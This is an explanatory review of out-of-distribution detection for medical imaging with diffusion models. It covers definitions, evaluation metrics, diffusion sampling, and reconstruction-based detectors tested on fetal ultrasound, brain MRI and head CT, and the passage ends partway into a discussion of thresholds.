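# Out-of-distribution detection with conditioned diffusion models in medical imaging

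## Unfamiliar images in the clinic and the basics of diffusion models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. In medical imaging, an OOD detector screens images for a diagnostic model. It scores how unfamiliar each image is, and when the score is too high, the system withholds the diagnostic model's answer and passes the case to a person. One way to build such a detector is with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images step by step.

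A fetal ultrasound scan typically covers 13 anatomies, but software for the heart needs only the heart frames. In *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Mishra, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort heart frames into five standard views, including the four-chamber view. The classifier can output only those five labels, so it assigns a heart view even to images of the abdomen, head or femur, and nothing in its output indicates the error. Eye clinics face a more obvious mismatch. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, reports that chest radiographs can enter a workflow meant for photographs of the retina, and that diagnostic systems may still return a probability for them.

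### What counts as unfamiliar

An image is in-distribution (ID), or familiar, if it is of the kind the model learned from, and OOD if it is not. The training set alone does not settle what counts as the same kind, so the definition also needs an intended use. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in their survey of the field, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, that a difference should count only if it affects something that matters for the task. For example, a known object against a new background is ID for a program that names objects but OOD for one that names scenes. Similarly, the picture of the fetal abdomen is OOD for the heart software even though nothing is wrong with the picture, and the heart views would be OOD for a program that measures abdomens.

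The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images is blurry. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. They see no objective way to decide at which step the photographs became OOD, and conclude that anyone who builds a test set has to make a subjective choice.

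An image can be unfamiliar because it shows an organ, disease or object that the training images never contained. It can also be unfamiliar because of how it was acquired, when the same anatomy comes from another scanner, hospital or protocol, or with an artefact such as blur. A diagnostic model cannot be right if the true disease is not among its labels, but it may well be right if only the acquisition has changed, because the correct label is still available. Hong and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray classifier that receives a poor-contrast X-ray of a patient with lung opacity, where much of what the classifier learned still applies. This is not so for a CT slice of the same patient, even though the diagnosis is the same. They therefore put changes of imaging modality or body region in a separate class, for which any prediction is meaningless.

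Real cases often mix the two. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) uses vascular stents, which are absent from its training images, as the unfamiliar content, and its external data come from a second clinical site with different scanners. If a detector flags a stent image from the second site, either the stent or the scanner may be the reason. Researchers also disagree on how to classify implants. Hong and colleagues count an artificial implant in a chest X-ray as a change of patient group, which puts it with scanner settings under "covariate shift", the usual name for changes that leave the label intact. The stent study treats an implant as a new structure.

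Unfamiliar images are also divided into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the familiar ones, and far-OOD images, which plainly differ from them. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) includes an example built on brain MRI. The familiar images are scans of one type (T1-weighted) from people with normal cognition or Alzheimer's disease. Brains with stroke lesions or large tumours are near-OOD, and MRI scans of the heart or abdomen are far-OOD. Brain scans from a scanner model withheld from training get a separate label, "covariate-shifted in-distribution".

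Other papers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses near-OOD for classes left out of training but taken from the same dataset, and far-OOD for a change of modality. This makes a head CT far-OOD relative to a head MRI, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues count it as near-OOD. A good near-OOD result in one paper may therefore be a poor guide to near-OOD performance in another. The fetal abdomen is also hard to classify. It is a different organ from the heart, which suggests far-OOD, but the two look much alike on ultrasound. Since resemblance makes detection hard, the abdomen belongs with the near-OOD cases.

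Plainly different images can be very easy to detect. In the VUNO study, a classical program used 39 hand-made features, such as the roundness of the bright region, to separate retinal photographs from skin photographs and endoscopy frames with up to 99.9% accuracy on external data. It had an advantage over most detectors because it had been trained on thousands of non-retinal images.

### Lesions, wrong answers and poor images

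Locating a lesion differs from OOD detection, though papers often use the same name for both. An OOD detector used as a gatekeeper classifies the image as a whole. Hong and colleagues separate the two by purpose, treating disease detection as a diagnostic task in itself and OOD detection as a way to protect another model from unsuitable inputs. A scan with a liver tumour is familiar input for a model that finds liver tumours, so a gatekeeper that rejected it would be harmful. *KLIP* (2026) is a lesion-finding method that uses a diffusion model trained on healthy CT scans to locate small local differences from such scans, including synthetic liver tumours.

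The 2023 Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge asked entrants to judge both the whole scan and each pixel. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) describes an entry whose diffusion-based part responded well to blur and to bias field, a slow drift of brightness across an MRI scan, but struggled with deformed anatomy and with patches of tissue swapped from one place to another. This is discouraging for anyone who cares more about what a scan shows than how it was acquired, though it is evidence about only one method.

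Predicting a classifier's errors is also a different task from OOD detection, and confusing these two does more harm. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, which only partly overlaps with the set of familiar images. A model may classify an OOD image correctly, in which case the detector rejects a correct answer. It may also misclassify a familiar image, which an ideal OOD detector will accept. The heart classifier shows the second problem. It was 88% accurate on heart images, so it assigns the wrong view to about one familiar frame in eight, and an OOD detector should not reject those frames.

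Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge safety monitors by the wrong predictions they stop. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes a related point, that in most applications classifiers also fail under shifts that leave the label unchanged. The objection is strongest for changes in how images are acquired. But when the heart classifier receives an image of an abdomen, every possible answer is wrong, so detecting the OOD image also detects the error. The classifier can still misread heart frames, and those errors need another safeguard.

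Hong and colleagues list poor image quality among seven factors that can make an image unfamiliar, but a quality grade cannot replace an OOD score. A sharp, well-exposed image of the abdomen would score highly on most quality checks but still be OOD for the heart software. A blurred heart view might be ID if the training set contained many blurred ones. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a task-based notion of quality, meaning how well an image suits a specific task, such as detecting a lesion. An image may look good and closely match a reference but fail that test because a small lesion has been lost from the image.

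### Scores, thresholds and counts

Every detector discussed below reduces an image to one number, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, the detector rejects image x if s(x) > τ and accepts it otherwise. Some detectors, such as the fetal heart detector of Mishra and colleagues, use a similarity instead, so images with low numbers are the ones likely to be OOD. The direction is a convention, but it is easy to confuse when comparing papers.

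Once the threshold is fixed, four counts describe the detector's performance on a test set. The table gives these counts for the fetal heart detector on 7,471 images. They are calculated from the precision, F1-score (a blend of precision and sensitivity) and accuracy that Mishra and colleagues report, with OOD as the "positive" class. Treating heart images as positive does not reproduce the reported accuracy.

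| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, abdomen or femur (OOD) | 2,380 | 782 | 3,162 |
| Heart view (ID) | 865 | 3,444 | 4,309 |

Sensitivity is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects (2,380 of 3,162, or 75%). Specificity is the share of ID images that it accepts (3,444 of 4,309, or 80%). Precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD (2,380 of 3,245, or 73%). Unlike the other two, precision depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test set, which was 42%.

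Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, so detectors with different thresholds are hard to compare on these two measures. Most papers therefore report first the AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ID image. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. An AUROC far below 50% means that the score does distinguish the two groups but tends to rate ID images as more suspicious.

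Gutbrod and colleagues also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly accepts 95% of ID images. Because this threshold fixes the false alarm rate on ID images at 5%, the "false positives" must be OOD images accepted as familiar rather than false alarms, so a lower FPR@95 is better.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

The diffusion model that Mishra and colleagues adapt comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling clean images in a controlled way:

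xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image and ε is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. The noise level t runs from 0 to T, with T = 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' experiments, and a larger t means more noise. The number ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") controls the mixture. Each step adds a little noise of variance βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors αₛ = 1 − βₛ from the first step up to t. Ho and colleagues increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the image has weight 0.95 and the noise has weight 0.32 at t = 100. By t = 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at t = 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006.

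A neural network, the denoiser, then learns to tell the noise from the image. It receives xₜ and t and returns a guess ε̂ at the noise that went in. Training minimises the average squared difference between the two:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

In each round of training, the computer draws a training image, a noise level and some noise, and mixes them using the first formula. The network makes a prediction from the result, and the computer adjusts the network's weights to make that prediction slightly better. The formula can produce any noise level directly, so the noise doesn't have to be added step by step. Training requires no labels or unfamiliar images.

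A guess at the noise also gives a guess at the clean image, since the first formula rearranges to x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ. This guess is good at low noise but vague at high noise, because many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026, *DUO*). The average is over images like those in the training set, so the denoiser uses what it has learned to fill in whatever the noise has wiped out. This is why one might hope to use it to test whether an image is familiar.

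To get a sharp image the model works backwards in small steps. From xₜ it computes a slightly cleaner xₜ₋₁:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

The bracket subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, and the last term adds a little fresh noise z, except at the final step. Starting from pure noise at t = T, this loop produces a new image that resembles the training images. It can also reconstruct a real image that has been only partly noised, and most of the detectors in the following sections rely on these reconstructions.

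The loop is slow because every step needs a pass through the network. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) reports that generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 20 hours on one graphics card. The paper's sampler, DDIM, uses the same trained network and changes only how it moves between noise levels. At each step, it estimates the clean image, then re-noises that estimate to a lower level using the same predicted noise. This lets it skip most of the levels, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. With σₜ set to zero, it also adds no fresh noise, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. (Song and colleagues write αₜ for what Ho and colleagues call ᾱₜ.) In a detector, this removes one source of randomness from the reconstruction, though the noise added to the input at the start is still random.

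*Pseudo Numerical Methods for Diffusion Models on Manifolds* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) treats denoising as solving a differential equation. Its pseudo linear multi-step (PLMS) sampler uses a standard method for such equations. At each step, it combines the latest noise prediction with the three before it, using weights of 55/24, −59/24, 37/24 and −9/24. The older predictions are already in memory, so the extra accuracy adds almost no computation. On small photographs, 50 steps gave better images than 1,000 steps of DDIM. This speed matters for detection because a single patient's image may need many reconstructions.

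Shrinking the image first also saves computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, in which an encoder E compresses the image into a smaller code z₀ = E(x₀), and all the noising and denoising happens on that code. The formulas stay the same with z in place of x, and a decoder turns the cleaned code back into an image in one pass. Compressing by a factor of 8 per side, for instance, turns a 256 by 256 grid into a 32 by 32 grid. Rombach and colleagues argue that most of the bits in an image describe detail that people barely perceive, and that modelling this detail wastes computation.

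That reasoning comes from image generation and deserves some caution here, because a radiologist may need barely perceptible detail. Compression also adds a second trained component to the detector. If the encoder and decoder lose detail, the loss appears in the reconstruction however well the diffusion model performs.

A denoiser can take other inputs, such as a class label, besides the noisy image and the noise level. This is called conditioning, and a model without it is unconditional.

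### Detecting without unfamiliar examples

A hospital cannot collect examples of every kind of image its software might receive, so most work on out-of-distribution detection with diffusion models concerns unsupervised detectors, which learn only from familiar images. Abdi and colleagues sort these detectors into three families, based on distance, likelihood or reconstruction.

Distance methods turn each image into a list of features, usually with a neural network, and measure how far the new image's features lie from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the new image's features, μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance. Deviations count for more in directions where the training images vary little. These methods often have to keep training features or class averages in memory. According to Hong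 and colleagues, the Mahalanobis version tends to detect changes in modality or body region well but new diseases poorly.

Likelihood methods train a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of familiar images, then reject any image whose density is too low. A serious weakness is that the model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes its likelihoods exactly, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference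 is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers.

The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the result. Two other generative models, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not score the photographs higher. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the location and variance of the two sets of pixel values and to the curvature of the model's density, which have little to do with what the pictures show.

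The likelihood score therefore performs worse than chance on this pair. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) measured an AUROC of 6.1% in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. Reversing the score would help here but fail when the two sets are swapped. With house numbers as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the ordinary score reaches 99.0%, so the reversed score would drop to 1.0%. Without examples of the unfamiliar images, nobody can know whether to reverse the score.

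A better idea is to reject images whose likelihood is either too high or too low. In the tests by Graham and colleagues, this "typicality" score raised the result to 88.6% on the same pair, but the result was only 40.3% when the unfamiliar images were faces. Density-of-states estimation, which checks several of the model's statistics together, reached 96.4% and 54.6% on the same two tests. Graham and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that all such fixes remain vulnerable to at least some OOD data.

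Reconstruction methods, the third family, rebuild the image with a model trained on familiar images and measure how much the result differs from the original, without estimating a density. They assume that the model will change unfamiliar images. Abdi and colleagues object that in medical imaging the model can reconstruct unfamiliar images almost intact, so the detector misses them. Javid and colleagues add that the model may even reconstruct an unfamiliar image better than a familiar one if the unfamiliar image is easier to denoise.

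## Reconstruction error as a test of familiarity

A diffusion model reconstructs an image by removing noise that the detector has added to it. The case for treating a large difference from the original, the reconstruction error, as a sign of unfamiliarity rests on four premises:

1. The model reconstructs familiar images well.
2. The model reconstructs unfamiliar images badly.
3. The chosen distance registers the difference.
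4. One threshold on that distance separates the two groups.

Training teaches the network to denoise familiar images, so it directly supports only the premise that the network will reconstruct those images well. It includes no unfamiliar images, so nothing in it penalises the network for reconstructing those well too. The model is meant to pull any input towards the kind of image it was trained on, but it may instead return an unfamiliar image almost unchanged. Javid and colleagues have proved that even an ideal denoiser can reconstruct unfamiliar images better than familiar ones.

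The detectors first used to test this argument date from 2022 to 2024. Many newer ones drop reconstruction error or combine it with another score, partly because of failures like the ones below.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Reconstruction detectors are older than diffusion models. Many used an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the image into a short code and another rebuilds the image from it. The code is a bottleneck, too short to represent every possible image, so training fits it to the features that familiar images share. The autoencoder should therefore reconstruct images poorly when they lack those features.

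The size of the code is hard to choose. Graham and colleagues (2022) explain that if the code is too short, the network reconstructs even familiar images poorly, and if it is too long, the network can pass any image through unchanged. No size suited all of their tests. Adding a layer, which shortens the code, raised the AUROC of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing from 75.0% to 95.1% against handwritten digits. The same change lowered the AUROC of an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs from 75.3% to 66.4% against faces. A hospital without examples of unfamiliar images cannot make this choice. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation*, a paper on finding lesions, still says that a key limitation is the tendency of powerful decoders to reconstruct anomalous regions.

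In a diffusion model, noise can serve as the bottleneck in place of the short code, because the model has to fill in whatever the noise removes. With very little noise, the model reconstructs almost any input intact, while with full noise it produces a new image unrelated to the input. The useful noise levels lie in between. The level is chosen at test time, so a single trained model can be used with any bottleneck from almost none to total.

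The noise schedule determines how much of the image is left. Graham and colleagues increase β linearly from 0.0015 to 0.0195 over 1,000 steps. Because every β is small, ᾱₜ is close to e raised to minus the sum of the βs up to step t. Over the first 100 steps, β averages about 0.0024, so the sum is about 0.24 and ᾱ is about 0.79. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last column divides the noise weight by the image weight, which gives the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel after the image is rescaled to full strength.

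| Noise level t | ᾱₜ | Image weight | Noise weight | Noise relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 4.4 |

If brightness runs from −1 to 1, the noise at t = 100 is about a quarter of that range. Edges and small structures remain visible, but faint texture is gone. At t = 250 the noise is more than half the range, which hides fine detail but leaves the shapes of organs visible. At t = 500 the noise is over twice the range, and a single pixel carries almost no information.

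Larger structures survive more noise because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and partly cancels out over an area. Averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels divides the noise by 8. At t = 500, this reduces it from 4.4 to about 0.55, making the block roughly as clear as a single pixel at t = 100. The broad layout of light and dark therefore remains visible even at t = 500. A large image also keeps more of its content than a small one at the same noise level, since each organ covers more pixels.

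Graham and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on 32-by-32-pixel images of house numbers. Its reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the inputs up to t = 500 or 600. Reconstructions of other pictures began to differ from the originals after t = 100 and bore almost no resemblance to them by t = 400. Beyond about t = 700, the model mostly generated new images for both groups. This model could therefore reconstruct familiar images but not unfamiliar ones over a wide range of noise levels.

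### A single noise level

One option is to use a single level from that range for every image. Wyatt, Leach and colleagues did this in *AnoDDPM* (2022) to find brain tumours. A recent survey, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, calls theirs the first diffusion method for detecting anomalies in medical images. They trained a model on slices from 100 MRI scans of healthy brains and tested it on 22 scans with tumours. The method noises a slice to t = 250, denoises it, and maps the squared error at each pixel. If the model has replaced the tumour with healthy-looking tissue, the tumour shows up as a bright patch on the map.

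They found the value of 250 by a grid search for this dataset, and the search appears to have used the tumour scans themselves. Two large tumours that they examined closely needed very different noise levels, so the noise level can't be chosen from the size of the abnormality alone.

Gaussian noise also worked badly for Wyatt and colleagues. It is equally strong at coarse and fine scales, but most of an image's contrast is in its coarse structure. The outline of a large tumour therefore survives the noise, and the model rebuilds it. They switched to simplex noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics that disturbs coarse structure much more. This raised the AUROC for separating tumour pixels from the rest by squared error from 60% to 86%.

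That advantage may not extend to judging whole images. When Graham and colleagues adapted AnoDDPM to do this, simplex noise worsened its performance, so they went back to Gaussian noise. *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) again favoured simplex noise, but at t = 50, where it reached an AUROC of 70.8%. Simplex noise gave clearly worse reconstructions of healthy brains than Gaussian noise, yet detected more anomalies. Reconstructing familiar images well is therefore not enough for good detection, and some loss of quality is acceptable if unfamiliar images are reconstructed even less well.

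The best noise level also changes with the images. Graham and colleagues raised t from 250 to 500 in their version of AnoDDPM. The AUROC rose from 37.8% to 51.0% with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, but fell from 94.2% to 79.9% with house numbers as the familiar set and faces as the unfamiliar one. A single noise level is easier to adjust than the length of an autoencoder's code, but finding the right setting for either takes unfamiliar images that nobody has in advance.

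### Averaging over a hundred noise levels

Graham and colleagues avoided the choice by using the whole range. Their 2022 method scores an image as follows:

1. Noise the image to 100 levels, t = 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, and reconstruct it from each one.
2. Compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through AlexNet, an existing image-recognition network, and measures how far apart their internal features are.
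3. Turn each of the 200 distances into a z-score, using familiar images held back for validation.
4. Average the 200 z-scores.

In symbols, the OOD score is

s(x) = (1/200) · Σ (dₘ,ₜ(x) − μₘ,ₜ) / σₘ,ₜ

where dₘ,ₜ is the distance by measure m (MSE or LPIPS) at noise level t, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance among the validation images, and the sum runs over both measures and all 100 levels. Without this step the heavily noised reconstructions would dominate the average, because their errors are large for every image. A z-score of 2 means that the error is two standard deviations above what is usual for a familiar image at that level.

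Levels at which the two groups behave alike add little to the score, so nobody has to find and remove them. The simple average of the 200 numbers also did better than combining them with a support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture model. Graham and colleagues suggest that these two methods overfitted to noisy signals.

The medical test used MedNIST, a collection of small images in six classes: hand X-ray, chest X-ray, abdominal CT, chest CT, head CT and breast MRI. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each class and tested it against the other five, at both 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 pixels. Their method's lowest AUROC in the twelve tests was 99.3%, compared with 87.7% for their single-level version of AnoDDPM and 54.9% for the likelihood of a Glow model.

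These results strongly support the argument when unfamiliar images differ plainly from familiar ones. They provide little evidence about harder cases, because every unfamiliar image showed a different body part or came from a different type of scanner, and usually both. Even a plain autoencoder scored between 89.5% and 99.7% on the same tests.

Reconstruction did worse in later medical tests. Abdi and colleagues rebuilt a diffusion detector of this family, conditioned on healthy images, as a baseline for their own method. Over six medical datasets, it averaged 75.8% on unseen classes from the same dataset and 77.4% on images from other datasets. For a model of skin images, images from other datasets were harder to detect (66.0%) than unseen skin classes (74.8%). The same happened with pneumonia X-rays. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that unfamiliar images are reconstructed badly,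 since the more obviously foreign images should then have been reconstructed worse. Abdi and colleagues tested their own reimplementation, not the 100-level method, so their results cannot show how that method would have done. But the 100-level method gave a weak result when Mishra and colleagues tried it on fetal hearts.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The PLMS sampler shortens the full denoising run to 100 steps, but each image is reconstructed from 100 noise levels, with one step for the lowest, two for the next, and so on up to 100. That makes 5,050 passes through the network for one image, compared with 50,500 for ordinary sampling. Using only every fourth starting level reduced this to 25 reconstructions and 1,225 passes, and lowered AUROC by an average of just 0.58 percentage points. With 13 reconstructions, the loss was 1.49 points. Graham and colleagues measured these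 losses only on small photographs and drawings, so they could be larger on medical images. They judged the method suitable for medical settings where an answer within minutes is acceptable, and the separate reconstructions can run in parallel.

### Masking instead of noise

Hiding parts of an image removes information from it, as adding noise does. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, proposed a method called Lift, Map, Detect, which has the diffusion model fill in the hidden parts. The idea is that familiar images lie on a surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Hiding parts of an image lifts it off its own surface, and the model then maps it towards the surface of the familiar images. A familiar image should land closer to where it started than an unfamiliar one.

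The method lays an 8 by 8 checkerboard over the image and hides every other square. The hidden squares start as pure noise. At each denoising step, the method resets the visible squares to the original image, noised to the current level, so that the model fills in the hidden squares to match. It does this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and the score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and the reconstructions. Repetition makes the score less dependent on chance, since the model sometimes fills in a familiar image wrongly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

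Over twelve pairs of small-image datasets, the method averaged 90.7%, the highest of the eight methods compared. It did much worse when the two datasets were alike. It reached 60.7% when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different categories, was the unfamiliar one. A Mahalanobis distance on features from a pretrained network reached 80.6% on that pair.

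The journal version, *Leveraging diffusion models for unsupervised out-of-distribution detection on image manifold* (Liu, Zhou and Weinberger, 2024), also tested noise in place of masks, with a single noise level and ten attempts per image. The average was 78.1% at t = 250, 90.1% at t = 500 and 82.0% at t = 750. A well-chosen noise level does almost as well as the checkerboard mask, but the mask pattern also has to be chosen well. A mask that hid one large square in the centre scored only 47.9% with handwritten digits as the familiar set and Japanese characters as the unfamiliar one, because it removed too much of the images in both sets.

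In one experiment, a model trained on photographs of bedrooms filled large masked patches with plausible but different furnishings, so its reconstructions of familiar images did not match the originals. In another, faces, which all share one layout, were reconstructed accurately under every mask. How well a model reconstructs familiar images therefore depends on how varied they are, as well as on how good the model is.

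The other experiment replaced the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a network trained specifically to infer hidden patches from visible ones. It had learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, but with small patches it also filled in house numbers accurately. Its AUROC was 6.5%, compared with 99.2% for the diffusion model. The ability to reconstruct images in general is a handicap in this task. Liu and colleagues think their diffusion model avoided the problem because it relies more on what it learned about the familiar images than on the visible surroundings. None of these tests used medical images.

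### What the distance registers

The choice of distance can decide the result even when the reconstructions are the same. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, Lift, Map, Detect scored 99.2% with LPIPS and 15.5% with MSE. Liu and colleagues describe the reconstructed house numbers as noisy and unlike the originals, so the model had changed the images but MSE barely reflected the change. Images of house numbers are mostly smooth, and small artefacts on a smooth background add little squared error. A detailed photograph can have a larger pixel error and still look right.

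MSE sometimes works better than LPIPS. With the two datasets swapped, MSE scored 98.7% and LPIPS 91.4%. Graham and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 100-level method. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, LPIPS alone reached 98.5% against house numbers but only 50.5% against faces, no better than guessing. MSE alone reached 40.2% and 70.3%. Averaging the two measures gave 97.9% and 68.5%, close to the better measure each time, which is the main reason to use them together.

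Medical images provide some support for this. In Abdi and colleagues' baseline, adding pixel error to LPIPS raised the average on unseen classes from 70.4% to 75.8%, but made almost no difference for images from other datasets. On one dataset of tissue images, LPIPS alone fell below chance, at 44.3%. LPIPS uses AlexNet features learned from everyday photographs, and their agreement with human judgements of similarity was also established outside medicine. The LPIPS distance between two scans may therefore be small even when they differ in a clinically important way.

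### Corrupted head scans

A year later, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) extended the multi-level method to whole CT scans of the head in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, the method's fullest medical test. A 3D scan is too large for ordinary diffusion, so they used latent diffusion and measured the distances on the decoded, full-size scan. They again averaged z-scores for MSE and LPIPS, now from 50 noise levels. The noise schedule differed slightly, so the weights in the earlier table do not apply exactly.

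The training set had 614 head scans and the validation set had 69, all from one study. The familiar test images were 47 head scans from an independent source, which makes the test more realistic than drawing every image from the same collection. The far-OOD images were 220 scans from ten other datasets, including scans of organs such as the lung, liver and prostate, and MRI of the head. The 705 near-OOD images were copies of the 47 familiar scans, altered by adding noise, changing the background value, flipping the scan along each of its three axes, cutting out a block of slices, removing the skull, or reducing every brightness value to 10% or 1%.

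They also trained three versions of the model, with codes compressed by a factor of 4, 8 or 16 along each side. The table shows the AUROC in per cent for the most informative cases.

| Test images | Compressed 4× | Compressed 8× | Compressed 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI of the hippocampus | 3.5 | 100 | 100 |
| MRI of the head | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Eight other far-OOD sets | 99.9–100 | 100 | 100 |
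| Brightness reduced to 1% | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Block of slices missing at the top | 46.1 | 94.6 | 99.8 |
| Left–right flip | 53.5 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| Faint noise | 59.7 | 59.3 | 54.5 |

With the two more compressed codes, the detector separated every far-OOD set perfectly. A competing method that used the likelihood from a transformer on the same 8× code scored 0% on three of those sets, all MRI. This is strong evidence for reconstruction over likelihood, but Graham and colleagues aligned every head scan to a standard template beforehand, which makes familiar images more alike and unfamiliar ones easier to spot. Many of the "near-OOD" scans were also easy to tell apart, such as those with the skull removed or the background turned white.

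The two results near chance differ in importance. The faint noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale that covered 115 CT units, so it changed a typical value by about one unit. This would probably not affect a diagnostic model, so missing it does no harm. Missing a left–right flip is more serious, because the flip could put a bleed on the wrong side of the brain. The head is nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored scan looks much like a normal scan of someone else, and the model is likely to reconstruct it with little change. Flips along the other two axes, which turn the head back to front or upside down, gave 100%.

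The failure of the least compressed model is more worrying. It rated almost every scan darkened to 1% as more familiar than a normal head scan, giving an AUROC of 0.3%. The AUROC was 3.5% for the hippocampus images, which also contain many values close to zero. Graham and colleagues explain that a larger code keeps more of its content at a given noise level, for the same reason that large structures survive in a large image. Going from 8× to 4× compression represents each piece of anatomy with eight times as many values, which cuts the noise in their average by a factor of about 2.8. The model could then reproduce the dark images with little error at many noise levels. Averaging over noise levels was supposed to remove the need for tuning, but the range of levels did not suit the larger code. Graham and colleagues proposed adjusting the noise schedule to the size of the code, but left this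 for future work.

### Deformed anatomy and the threshold

In the same year, Huijben and colleagues built their challenge entry on the 2022 code, using simplex noise and a single noise level, among other changes. They had 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans, and made test cases by damaging 40 scans of each kind. At t = 10 or 50, the model reproduced abnormal regions faithfully, and at t = 500 or 800 it distorted the whole image. They chose t = 200 after testing different values on the damaged scans.

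The detector coped with blur but struggled with stretched anatomy, swapped patches and blacked-out slices. Huijben and colleagues conclude that the model lacked anatomical awareness. It processed one 2D slice at a time, so it could not compare a slice with its neighbours, and they recommend trying 3D models. The 3D model in the head CT study detected missing blocks of slices well at the two higher compressions, which fits this explanation, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

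It is also unclear which premise failed. The model may have copied the stretched anatomy, or it may have changed the anatomy and the comparison missed the change. Huijben and colleagues compared images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, then smoothed the resulting map heavily before applying a threshold. Smoothing removes false alarms at single pixels, but it can also remove thin or scattered differences. Anyone trying to improve such a detector would need to look at the reconstructions, because a better distance measure cannot help if the model has copied the input.

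Unlike most of these studies, theirs set a threshold. It accepted all of the undamaged brain scans in the validation set and 96% of the abdominal ones, so it suited the familiar images well, but the missed scans fell on the same side of it. Familiar images can also differ among themselves. When Liu and colleagues treated house numbers as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC for individual pairs of classes ranged from 84% to 97% and was relatively low for the digits 3 and 5. A single threshold would therefore be stricter for some kinds of familiar image than for others.

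The darkened head scans scored below almost all normal scans, so a single threshold low enough to catch them would also have rejected nearly every normal head scan.

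## When unfamiliar images look familiar and familiar images vary widely

A good threshold can be hard to find when unfamiliar images share most of their structure with familiar ones, or when the familiar images differ a lot among themselves. Mishra and colleagues argue that existing detectors fail under either condition, and their test case, fetal heart ultrasound, has both.

A single threshold τ separates the two groups perfectly only if

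highest score of any familiar image < τ < lowest score of any unfamiliar image

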